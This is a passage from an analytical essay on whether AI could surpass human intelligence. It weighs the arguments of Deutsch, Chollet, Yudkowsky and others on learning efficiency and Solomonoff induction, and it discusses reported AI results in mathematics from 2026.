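The astronomer Martin Rees doubts that premise. As Deutsch describes his view, people can comprehend quantum mechanics and apes can't, so extraterrestrials might comprehend something we can't, however much hardware we add. Deutsch admits that no experiment could prove this wrong, but objects that people could make such claims about anything, including that a robot with prepared sentences had replaced Patel a minute earlier. He thinks anyone who proposes a limit has to explain why it exists, as mathematicians can for undecidable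 propositions because they have a proof. He adds that even if the laws of physics contained an undecidable function, we could still understand them, since we could write the function into the equations and study its properties without being able to calculate its values.

This is a good reason not to assume a limit, but it isn't evidence that there is none. A mind can have limits it can't explain, as apes do with quantum mechanics.

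People can easily mistake missing knowledge for a limit of this kind. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute imagines showing the design of an air conditioner to someone from 1517. That person couldn't tell that it would cool a house, because nobody yet knew how a gas's temperature depends on its pressure. Yudkowsky uses the example to show how far one civilisation can get ahead of another, but it supports Deutsch's view at least as well, because a good teacher could explain the missing physics in an afternoon. An AI's result that baffled everyone would be evidence against Deutsch only if people still couldn't follow it after patient teaching.

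Even if people could eventually create every explanation, they might take far too long to find some of them. A computer that can run any program still needs the right one. There are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible programs of 300 bits, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so nobody could find a good one by trying them all. If one mind tries fifty explanations before it reaches the right one and another tries fifty billion, the first is better at choosing what to try, even if both think at the same speed. Deutsch's conclusion has no time limit, so it doesn't rule out this kind of superiority.

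### Differences between people

Patel asked whether Deutsch's view fits the differences between people. He said that 21–24% of Americans were at the lowest level in a survey of adult literacy and couldn't, for example, find the expiry date on a driving licence. He asked whether they could create the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch answered that they could, though they might first have to learn a great deal about our intellectual culture. Brain damage can make a task impossible for someone, but he thought it couldn't explain the difficulties of almost a quarter of the population. He thought the cause must be their "software", the programs and ideas in their minds. He compared them with Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin but doesn't want to go through the process of learning it. When Deutsch's own relatives had to migrate, they quickly learned languages they had never expected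 to speak.

Patel replied with studies of identical twins adopted at birth by different families. He said the twins' IQ scores correlate at 0.8, about as closely as one person's scores on two different days. Deutsch suggested that parents might unknowingly respond to some unmeasured trait that the twins share. How well they treated a child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half might then determine the child's IQ. This is possible but not very plausible, because adoptive parents in different countries would all have to respond to the trait in nearly the same way.

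Deutsch doesn't need this explanation. He accepts that software can be genetic and says only that it can be changed, and he could also accept inherited differences in speed and memory. His view would be false if there were an idea that some healthy people could never learn, however long they tried, but twin studies don't test for that.

Deutsch's appeal to software raises a different problem. If software alone can account for the difference between someone who invents a theory and someone who struggles to read a driving licence, then better software makes a very large difference, and a machine might have better software than any person. Deutsch could answer that people would learn it from the machine, but they would still be behind while they were learning, and the machine might keep improving.

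Deutsch's argument also depends on a sharp line between people and animals, because if the ability to create explanations came in degrees, some minds might have more of it than we do. Patel described a cat that works out that it can open a door by jumping on the handle, which looks like forming a simple theory and testing it. Deutsch attributes such behaviour to very sophisticated inherited programs, and points out that animals can't tell one another stories. He may be right about the cat, but the lack of storytelling among animals fits a scale with large gaps as well as it fits a single threshold.

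### Chollet on how efficiently people learn

Chollet's argument also has three premises:

1. Intelligence is the efficiency with which a mind turns experience into skill at new tasks.
2. This efficiency has an upper bound.
3. People are already close to the bound.

Therefore no mind could be much more intelligent than people are.

In the 2026 post that Towell quotes, Chollet calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compares increasing it to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, because once the ball is nearly spherical, further improvement is marginal. Towell takes him to mean that people are close to a formal ideal of learning called Solomonoff induction.

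*On a measure of intelligence* suggests that there may be more to intelligence than efficient learning. If so, a mind could surpass us in some other respect even if we were already at the bound on learning efficiency. The third premise is even more open to doubt. Suppose the best possible learner needs 10 examples to master a task. If people need 12, no machine can do much better, but if they need 1,000, a machine could be a hundred times as efficient. There is a bound in both cases, so its existence doesn't show how close people are to it.

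### Solomonoff induction

The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff worked out his method of prediction in the 1960s. Suppose a learner has to predict a series of coin flips. It treats every computer program that prints a series of heads and tails as a possible explanation, and gives a program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so that each extra bit halves the weight. After each flip, it discards the programs that printed the wrong result. Its next prediction is:

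probability of heads = weight of remaining programs that print heads next ÷ weight of remaining programs that print anything next

Suppose only three programs remain. The 5-bit and 8-bit programs print heads next, and the 7-bit program prints tails. Their weights are 8/256, 1/256 and 2/256, so the probability of heads is 9/11, or about 82%. The full method uses infinitely many programs.

If a 20-bit program produces the flips and the learner always bets on the result with more weight, the learner makes at most 20 mistakes, however long the series continues. The weights add up to at most 1 at the start, if no program is the beginning of a longer one. Whenever the learner is wrong, at least half of the remaining weight was on the wrong result, and the learner discards it. After m mistakes, at most 2⁻ᵐ is left. The true program is never discarded, so at least 2⁻²⁰ is always left, and m can't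 be more than 20.

No computer can carry out the method in full. It would have to determine which programs will eventually print another result and which will run forever without doing so, and Turing proved that no general procedure can do this. For example, a program might search for a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture and print "heads" only if it finds one. Nobody could predict its output without settling the conjecture.

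A learner could approximate the method by limiting how long each program runs, but MIRI is right to call the method "utterly intractable". There are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ programs of up to 100 bits, and a computer performing 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 80,000 years to run each of them for one step.

This causes problems for Chollet if Solomonoff induction is the bound he has in mind. The bound concerns only data and ignores computing time, so a learner that can compute more may get closer to it. If people fall short partly because they can't consider enough explanations, a mind with more speed and memory could learn from fewer examples. That mind would then be more intelligent by Chollet's definition, although he treats speed and memory as advantages separate from intelligence.

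The other problem is that a program's length depends on the programming language. A rule that takes 20 bits in one language might take 120 in another, which raises the guaranteed limit from 20 mistakes to 120. The difference hardly matters over a million flips, but human learning is impressive because people need so few examples, and with so few, the choice of language can matter more than the data. So there may be no neutral way to measure how close people are to the limit.

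### How close people are to the bound

Yudkowsky was replying to an earlier essay by Chollet, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, which denied that general intelligence exists. Chollet cited the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method does better than chance on average across all possible problems. Yudkowsky answered that most possible problems have no pattern to find, while our world has many patterns. He compared several ways of predicting coin flips, including Laplace's rule, which estimates the probability of heads after M heads and N tails as (M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2).

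The table adapts his comparison. The last column is an extra case, in which heads and tails stand for the binary digits of π.

| Predictor | A coin that lands heads 73% of the time | The pattern HTTHTT… | The binary digits of π |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 73% heads | Right from the first flip | Never improves | Never improves |
| Laplace's rule | Very close after a couple of hundred flips | Settles on 1/3 heads | Settles on about 1/2 |
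| A person | Roughly right after many flips | Soon almost certain of each flip | Probably sees no pattern |
| Solomonoff induction | Learns the frequency | Soon almost certain of each flip | Eventually almost certain, because a short program prints the digits |

The predictors lower in the table can learn more kinds of pattern. One learner can therefore be more general than another in a world like ours, even though none is best at every conceivable problem. People are far from optimal on problems like the one in the π column.

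Towell uses the same theorem to argue that people can't be close to the optimum in general, and Yudkowsky's answer weakens that argument too. Towell argues more convincingly that evolution shaped human thinking for certain problems, such as keeping track of relationships in a small group, so people may be close to the optimum on those problems and far from it on others.

*Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017) gives an example of how uneven human ability is. The brain solves complicated differential equations in milliseconds whenever someone catches a ball, yet most people can't multiply two two-digit numbers in their heads. By contrast, a careful adult already plays noughts and crosses perfectly, so no superintelligence could do better. Chollet could fairly reply that mental arithmetic tests working memory, since children learn the method for multiplying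 from a modest number of examples and can use it easily on paper.

Towell accepts that people are very efficient learners, on the evidence that they score about 85% on Chollet's ARC puzzles while AI systems score much lower. By late 2026, however, GPT-6 Astra with its reasoning preserved needed about half as many actions as the human baseline on the ARC-AGI-3 games. If people were close to the bound on these games, no learner starting with similar knowledge could have beaten them by so much.

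Chollet also argued in his earlier essay that if the brain were what mattered most, people with extremely high IQs would have extraordinary power over the world, and they don't. Yudkowsky replied that all human brains have nearly the same design. Suppose a new mental ability required ten genes, each carried by half the population. Only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, too few for evolution to favour the genes for their combined effect. Evolution therefore can't easily give a few geniuses complex mental machinery that everyone else lacks, and the differences between people reveal little about how much minds could differ.

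This is a good answer to the argument from IQ, but it doesn't settle where the bound is. Yudkowsky also argues that a limit may be too far away to be reassuring. He compares taking comfort in one to saying that a supernova is harmless because its temperature is finite.

### The case for a better kind of mind

Yudkowsky tests any argument that people are near the limit by asking why it wouldn't have applied to chimpanzees too. The fact that even the cleverest chimpanzee doesn't build rockets is no evidence that a person can't. The difference between chimpanzees and people doesn't seem to be only one of speed and memory. In a 2007 experiment at Kyoto University, a young chimpanzee called Ayumu beat students at remembering where numerals had flashed on a screen, although people who practised the task later caught up. Like Vinge's fast dog, a chimpanzee that thought a thousand times faster presumably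 still couldn't learn algebra.

In his earlier essay, Chollet attributes much of the human advantage to civilisation. He writes that a clever person who grew up in the jungle would be "but a hairless ape". This helps to explain why nobody built rockets 10,000 years ago, but not why chimpanzees who grow up with human teachers never learn what children learn. Kaj Sotala reports in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* that Bostrom uses this failure of trained animals to illustrate quality superintelligence.

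The comparison shows that minds can differ in quality, but not that any mind could be as far above us as we are above chimpanzees. Deutsch could say that people have crossed a threshold and that there is no second one. Written numbers have a threshold of this kind. Tally marks can't record very large numbers in practice, whereas decimal notation can express any whole number, so no later notation can express more. But some notations make calculation much easier than others, and minds with the same range might similarly differ greatly in how easily they think.

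Bostrom also points to people who lack a particular ability, such as those whose autism makes social life difficult. Face blindness may be a clearer case. People who have it can see eyes and noses well and may have excellent memories, yet they fail to recognise their friends' faces. They rely instead on voices, hair or ways of walking, which is slower and less reliable.

Most of us evolved a special ability for recognizing faces because our ancestors needed it. They had no such need for a special ability to grasp quantum systems or the interactions of thousands of genes, so perhaps we are all "blind" to such things and use equations as substitutes. Deutsch would answer that a device could supply the missing ability. But until people had that device, a mind that already had the ability would be ahead of them.

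### Better simulation and pattern recognition

Sotala makes the most detailed case for improvement. He asks how much better than people an AI could become at using small amounts of data to learn which actions will achieve its goals. He divides human expertise into recognising patterns and using them to simulate what might happen.

His evidence on simulation includes a forecasting contest run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which people estimated the probability of political events. Their errors are measured by the Brier score, which is 2 × (1 − p)² if a forecaster gives an event a probability of p and it happens. A perfect forecast scores 0, and always saying 50% scores 0.5. After the first year, the best participants, the "superforecasters", scored 0.25, the same as someone who always gave the correct outcome a probability of about 65%. The others scored 0.37, equivalent to about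 57%. After the second year, the superforecasters scored 0.07, equivalent to about 81%, although they were by then forecasting different events.

The superforecasters were also more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead. Sotala thinks they probably didn't consider vastly more factors than the others, since some spread only a few hours a day across many forecasts. Their advantage therefore probably came more from choosing and weighing factors well than from holding more of them in mind. That is a difference in quality, but it is between people, and effort and teamwork may account for some of it.

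Another of Sotala's examples concerns Poland's change from socialism to a market economy. A professor predicted the result fairly accurately from inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate. Less sophisticated experts named only the first two factors and couldn't simulate the change at all. The professor's main error was to expect the government to close unproductive factories as ruthlessly as it had promised. Accounting for the government's caution would have added only one more factor, so a mind might greatly improve a prediction with a small addition if it knew what to add.

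According to research that Sotala cites, people's mental simulations usually involve about three causes and six steps. An AI might handle thousands of causes, but much of this advantage would come from memory and computing power, where Deutsch and Chollet already accept that machines could surpass us. But Sotala also says that adding RAM to a simulated brain wouldn't enlarge its working memory, which may depend on how well the brain separates relevant from irrelevant information. If so, a larger working memory might require a better way of thinking, and Deutsch would be wrong to treat memory as simply a matter of more hardware.

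Sotala illustrates pattern recognition with a fire lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire. The lieutenant felt something was wrong and ordered everyone out. The floor then collapsed into a burning basement he hadn't known about. At first he attributed his decision to extrasensory perception. In a later interview he worked out that the water had done too little, the room had been too hot and the fire had been too quiet.

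Towell argues that hunches arise when the brain detects a pattern too complex for conscious thought. The lieutenant's pattern consisted of only three signs, and he could describe it afterwards, so a hunch need not involve anything beyond human understanding. But a mind that could consciously combine the signs would have known at once that there might be a fire below.

Better pattern recognition can also make a field more predictable. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists learned which signs to look for. But no mind, however intelligent, can predict the toss of a fair coin, and small errors in measuring the weather grow until a long-range forecast is useless. Sotala accepts these limits and argues only that people are unlikely to have reached them in every field.

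He also doubts that learning ability stops being useful just above the human level. The size of the birth canal, the energy the brain uses and the speed of signals between neurons all limit human intelligence. None of these limits is related to how useful more intelligence would be, so it would be a coincidence if the benefits ran out at the same point.

Within the human range, at least, higher ability continues to go with greater achievement. Sotala cites the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which followed over 5,000 exceptionally able Americans:

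| Group | Earned a doctorate | Got tenure at a top-50 US university | Earned a patent |
|---|---|---|---|
| General population | About 1% | – | 1% |
| Lowest quarter of the top 1% in ability | 20% | 0.4% | 3.8% |
| Highest quarter of the top 1% | 32% | 3% | 7.5% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | – | – | 19% |

These figures don't support the idea that extra ability stops mattering once someone is in the top 1%. They are weaker evidence that the ablest people think in a better way, because part of their advantage may come from speed, working memory and better schools.

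### A slow and forgetful genius

A hypothetical mind needs a month to think through what a person can in a day, and it forgets whatever it doesn't write down. But once every ten years it produces a theory that no person would have found in a thousand years. Would it be a superintelligence?

A mind that produced better theories than ours but thought more slowly wouldn't meet the definitions that require superior performance in nearly every field, because it would be too slow to work as an interpreter or an air traffic controller. It wouldn't even be what Bostrom calls a quality superintelligence, which has to be at least as fast as a human mind. Yet many people would judge from its theories that it was more intelligent than we are.

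Charles Darwin is a milder human example of uneven ability. He wrote that he was not especially quick and could never remember a date or a line of poetry for more than a few days. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* predicts that AI will be uneven too, sometimes combining superhuman insight with surprising errors even within one domain.

Speed might still be able to replace whatever makes the slow mind special. To find out, one could ask how long an ordinary mind would need to match it on harder and harder problems. The figures here are invented:

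| Time the slow mind needs | Time an ordinary mind needs, case A | Time an ordinary mind needs, case B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 100 days | 100 days |
| 1 month | About 8 years | 1,000 years |
| 1 year | 100 years | It never succeeds |

In case A, an ordinary mind that ran a hundred times faster would always keep up, so a fixed increase in speed can make up for the slow mind's better ideas. In case B, no increase in speed is enough, and the slow mind has something that the hypothetical system might lack. Chess programs are slight evidence for case B, since the speed advantage an older version of Stockfish needs to match a newer one grows as games get longer. Face blindness may be closer to case A. Someone who has it could in principle compare photographs with a ruler, which would be extremely slow but might work.

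### What each side has to show

Deutsch has to show that people have crossed a threshold past which they can reach any explanation. Even if they have, another mind might find explanations far more readily. Chollet has to show that people are close to the bound on the problems that matter, and that a machine with more time and memory couldn't get much closer. People who believe in a better kind of thinking have to find a real example of case B, in which ordinary minds fall further behind as problems get harder, even with good notes and plenty of time.

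A machine might find a theory that people had missed, using the same evidence and trying far fewer ideas. If people could understand the theory once the machine explained it, the discovery would count against Chollet's claim but not Deutsch's. A theory would refute Deutsch's claim only if people could not understand it whatever help they had.

Deutsch and Chollet could both accept that no machine could ever surpass the hypothetical system, and still refuse to call it a greater intelligence than ours. For Deutsch it would have the same range as a person, and for Chollet about the same efficiency. Someone who judges minds by their results could agree with all of this and still call the system a superintelligence, so they would disagree only about the word. But anyone who expects a better kind of thinking also expects later machines to surpass the system, and neither Deutsch nor Chollet has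 ruled that out.

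## Superhuman results from less efficient learners

The hypothetical system learns as efficiently as a person, whereas current AI models need far more data, at least in training. Yet in 2026 these models settled mathematical problems that people had been unable to solve for decades. If systems that learn less efficiently than people can become superintelligent, then human-level skill acquisition isn't necessary for superintelligence. That would leave open whether it is sufficient when combined with superhuman speed and memory.

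### How much data people and models need

In a 2026 essay, *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million words by adulthood. AI companies train their best models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Even ten trillion would be 50,000 times as much, and Patel puts the difference at close to a millionfold.

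The gap is smaller for driving but still very large. Patel assumes a teenager practices for about 20 hours, and he also counts the previous 16 years of physical experience as training data. At 16 waking hours a day, that makes about 93,000 hours. He estimates that Waymo and Tesla needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much for their self-driving cars, the equivalent of 93 million hours or more.

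Reinforcement learning is just as wasteful. A student might practise a textbook problem once or twice, while a common training method has the model attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times. Companies also pay hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and marking schemes, even for skills as narrow as turning old documents into polished Word files. Patel suspects that recent progress came mainly from more and better data, and that models have hardly improved at learning from the same amount of data.

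Inefficient learning can still make commercial sense. If a person had to read every public program on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer, nobody would pay for the training. But a company only has to train a model once, on many machines in parallel, and can then spread the cost over billions of sessions. Speed and copying make up for inefficient learning wherever there is enough data.

### Objections to the comparison

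People may seem to need little data only because evolution did most of their training. Patel replies that the genome is far too small to contain anything like a trained model. He puts it at 3 gigabytes (its three billion letters would actually fit in one gigabyte), while the largest models take up terabytes. He thinks evolution more likely supplied good learning rules and goals. Even so, a few megabytes of the right assumptions might save a learner a vast amount of data. His stronger reply is that even after a model has read trillions of tokens, each further skill takes a lot of data, whereas an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language.

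The figure of 200 million words also leaves out everything people see, hear and touch. Patel estimates that including it would raise the total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which reduces the gap to about a thousandfold. He doubts that this information makes people intelligent, because blind people and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else. But a blind person still hears and touches things, so these examples show only that no single sense is essential.

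A third possibility is that models are simply too small. Larger models learn more from each token, and Patel guesses that the best ones have about 5 trillion parameters (adjustable numbers), compared with the brain's 100 trillion synapses. He answers with the "Chinchilla" scaling law, a formula that DeepMind researchers fitted to their models in 2022:

loss = E + A ÷ N^0.34 + B ÷ D^0.28

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, N is its number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A and B are constants. When a company divides its computing power optimally between model size and data, the term with N is about 0.82 times the term with D. In an infinitely large model the term with N would disappear, so the term with D could be 1.82 times as large without increasing the loss. The model could then reach the same loss with about 8.5 times less data, since 1.82^(1 ÷ 0.28)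 ≈ 8.5. Patel rounds this to ten, which is far too little to close a gap of thousands.

The calculation is a good reason to doubt that size alone will close the gap. But it assumes the formula holds far beyond the models the researchers tested, and it doesn't cover other ways of learning. Patel concludes that people are on a different curve, so a better learning method might put machines on that curve too.

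His essay doesn't discuss learning within the context window, which may be the most important exception. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes this kind of learning as already much more sample-efficient than training from scratch, though it still has some big weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 is an example. A model trained very inefficiently can therefore still learn some new things quickly, which may have contributed to the mathematical results.

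### Old tools in new places

Insight usually means seeing early which approach is worth trying. A mathematician with little insight can still succeed by knowing more tools or trying more approaches. AI models have read most of the literature and don't get tired, so their successes might be due in large part to knowledge and search.

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, is close to pure search. A language model repeatedly rewrites programs, a separate test scores them, and the system keeps the best ones. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), mathematicians tried it on 67 problems. It improved slightly on the best known solution to 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians, noted that an expert might have obtained any one of these results in a few months. No single expert would have obtained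 all of them in that time, so the achievement was mostly its breadth.

The first major result concerned the unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs among n points on a plane that can be exactly one unit apart. With neighbouring points one unit apart, nine points in a line give eight pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives twelve. With a carefully chosen grid, Erdős obtained about n^(1 + C ÷ log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The exponent falls towards 1 as n grows, and he conjectured that no arrangement could keep it a fixed amount above 1.

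On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's arrangements have at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. The model built a lattice in many dimensions and projected it onto the plane. It built the lattice using algebraic number theory, a field that seemed to have little to do with the problem. OpenAI had not designed the model for mathematics.

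Experts disagreed about how original the proof was. Arul Shankar, a number theorist, thought it showed that AI models can have "original ingenious ideas". Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematical work, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model hadn't invented anything fundamentally new. Both can be right, because the model used existing tools in a new way. Most experts had believed Erdős and tried to prove the conjecture. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard thinks the mathematicians who checked the answer would have found a counterexample if they had spent the same time looking for one.

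The model must have had some sense of direction, though that account makes its success sound like the result of persistence. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the experts, said that AIs can "play for longer and in more treacherous waters" than mathematicians. But the model wrote only hundreds of pages before it reached the proof, and a blind search through number theory would never have succeeded in so few. This evidence is weaker than it would otherwise be, because OpenAI had given the model a whole collection of Erdős's problems and this was the one it solved.

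At the time, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto thought the model had been lucky to find a case where experts had missed something, but he guessed that such cases would not be rare. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 706 significant results at once in October. This suggests that Litt's guess was correct.

### A counterexample that looked like a miracle

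The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to send each point of a space to another point. The conjecture was that if such a map is locally reversible everywhere, meaning that no two nearby points land in the same place, then it is reversible as a whole. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a counterexample in three dimensions. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked it by computer in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They note that Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the AI model Claude Fable with work that led to the map.

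The map isn't reversible, because it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this with a little arithmetic.

Finding the map is much harder. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao calculates that local reversibility requires about 1,300 coefficients to all equal zero. The map's three polynomials have only 360 adjustable coefficients, 120 each. Tao concludes that brute force would be highly unlikely to find a map that works.

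Tao's explanation starts with the operation of multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one, which isn't reversible. For example, the cubic (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) is such a product in three ways, because any of the three brackets can be the linear factor. But if the two factors change only slightly, the root of the linear one hardly moves, so one can still tell which of the cubic's roots it is. With a suitable scaling, the operation is therefore locally reversible. One then has to restrict its domain to something equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space, and Tao admits that he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation of why this works.

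This is evidence against blind search, but it doesn't show that the model had the geometric idea. It might have searched through a well-chosen family of maps until one worked. Either way, the result offers little support for the view that AI has ideas beyond human understanding, since mathematicians had a good explanation by the day after the announcement.

### Something no example can prove

Examples settled both of those conjectures, but the next result needed an argument about every possible method. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices (grids of numbers) by the school method takes about n³ steps. Over several decades, mathematicians had lowered the exponent to about 2.37, and many expected it to reach 2. Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that on 24 November OpenAI released a 111-page AI-generated proof, partly checked by computer,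 that the lowest possible exponent is exactly 9/4. At that exponent, doubling n multiplies the number of steps by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the school method.

OpenAI had published the faster method in October, and a search could in principle find a method by chance. But the November proof also has to show that nothing faster is possible, which requires an argument covering every method, including those nobody has thought of. A lucky example wouldn't be enough for that, though a model might still look for the argument by searching through possible proofs.

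People could follow at least the first half. On 27 October the computer scientist Amir Shpilka published *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, which explains the faster method to other researchers.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is the conjecture that all the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, apart from some obvious ones, lie on a single line. The zeros determine how prime numbers are distributed. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis. But by drawing on decades of earlier research, it raised the share of zeros proven to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. By October an AI had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that rules out zeros in part of the region where they might be. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the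 Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) notes that human experts had unpacked that proof.

On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it, after volunteers had confirmed that the code proves the right statement and several independent programs had checked every step.

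Nobody yet understands the proof. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don’t even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). Reading that version at a page a minute for eight hours a day would take over 500 days.

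It is therefore too early to say how much insight the proof contains. Tao had said in March that mathematicians prize such problems because they are fairly sure that a solution needs a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. The proof may contain either, somewhere in its 17 million lines. Or it may show that he was wrong, and that known techniques are enough if applied with superhuman persistence. The length slightly favours the second explanation, but the first proof of a theorem is often much clumsier than later ones.

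A person may also have proved the same result. Williams reports that mathematicians are still checking a 900-page draft proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who wrote it without AI and had shared it with others months before. His draft has less than half a per cent as many pages as the AI's proof. If it is correct, the AI's proof would be poor evidence that a machine had proved something people can't, though it would still contain a superhuman amount of detailed reasoning.

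In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede deny that such a result is much of an achievement. They argue that people should be able to share a proof, understand it and gain insight from it. This is a reasonable view of what mathematicians want, but it doesn't make the Riemann hypothesis any less true. Similarly, a bridge designed by a machine can be safe even if nobody can follow the machine's calculation. If superintelligence is defined by results, their argument gives no reason to deny that a system is superintelligent.

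### Why mathematics is a favourable case

By definitions based on results, a learner that needed trillions of tokens can be superhuman in at least part of one field. Mathematics suits such a learner unusually well because it has a large written literature, a model can practise without waiting for real-world results, and a program like Lean can check whether a proof is correct.

Most work is harder to check automatically. Someone planning a wedding has to deal with a particular family, and no program can check whether the seating plan will cause a quarrel. Williams raises the possibility that AI models will solve the hardest mathematical problems while struggling with tasks like this one. A superintelligence in the usual sense would have to do well at both. An inefficient learner could become one only if someone supplied enough examples or practice for nearly every kind of work, including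 work that changes every year.

### Researchers who need a textbook

Forethought expects the same unevenness when AI first matches human AI researchers, which it defines as the point where a company would make about as much progress with only its AIs as with only its human researchers. The AIs will then be more numerous, faster and more knowledgeable than the humans. Since they are only equal overall, they must be worse at something, and Forethought thinks this will be sample efficiency and generalisation (how well they apply what they have learned to new situations).

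Inefficient learning would matter most when AI systems doing research invented something new. Current models understand the Transformer, the design behind most language models, because they have read millions of tutorials, discussions and programs that use it, not just the original paper. If AI systems invent a replacement, nobody will have written about it yet, so they may understand it less well than human researchers would, even if they match humans on existing techniques.

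Forethought calls this problem the "paradigm tax". The AIs could write papers about the new technique and add them to the next model's training data, but a handful of papers is too little for a learner that needs millions of examples. They would have to generate a large and varied literature, and models often learn less from text written by AI than from text written by people. Companies could also develop better learning methods, or avoid promising techniques that their AIs can't yet use well. All of these would slow progress, but Forethought expects the effect to be fairly small. It would be surprised if data shortages more than doubled the time that a rapid, self-accelerating improvement in AI software would otherwise take.

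The hypothetical system wouldn't have this disadvantage, because it could learn a new technique from a few papers, as a person does. This is probably the clearest advantage of efficient learning over speed, copies and knowledge. The disadvantage may be smaller in mathematics, though. A proof of 17 million lines presumably includes many intermediate results that appear in no textbook, yet the model built on them, using Lean to catch its mistakes.

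An AI that learns inefficiently might also invent an efficient learner through its research. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero, the learning method Google DeepMind used for chess, works for Go too. Forethought argues that an AI could similarly develop a better learning method on digital tasks and then use it for jobs in the physical world. If so, superhuman research could come before human-level skill acquisition and produce it. By the earlier reasoning about indirect reach, the possibility of inventing such a learner doesn't make the first system a superintelligence.

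### Whether such a mind has a rank

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel would object to asking whether an uneven system is more intelligent than a person. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, they define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are countless goals and environments and no correct way to weigh them, so any single score is arbitrary. They call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", because AI combines strengths and weaknesses in ways we don't expect.

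An invented example shows how much depends on the weights:

| | Mathematics | Programming | Nursing | Teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The best people | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| An uneven AI | 40 | 20 | 6 | 8 |

The AI's unweighted average is 18.5, well ahead of the people's 10. But far more people work as nurses and teachers than as mathematicians and programmers. If nursing and teaching each count for 45% and the other two for 5% each, the AI's average falls to 9.3, and the people are ahead. They are also ahead if each mind is scored by its worst ability, and none of these methods is obviously wrong.

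Bostrom's definition avoids averages by requiring superiority in virtually all domains, and this AI would not meet it because it is superior in only two of the four. But that result depends on how people divide the domains. If they split mathematics into 37 branches and left the other three fields whole, the same AI would be superior in 38 of 40 domains, or 95%, which might well count as "virtually all". The objection therefore applies to domain-by-domain comparisons as well as to IQ scores.

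The objection doesn't make the original question meaningless, however. Whether a system proves theorems better than any person is still a clear question, and so is whether a learner with human efficiency, great speed and a superhuman memory would do so. But the objection does rule out calling a system superintelligent without noting the exceptions. A useful claim would list the kinds of work in which the system outperforms the best people and those in which it doesn't.

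Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that one absurd error doesn't prove that a system lacks intelligence, and that an excellent result on one kind of task doesn't guarantee ability on others. A program that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot, but so do people, as optical illusions show. As an example of the second point, proving the Riemann hypothesis is no evidence that Claude could run a hospital ward.

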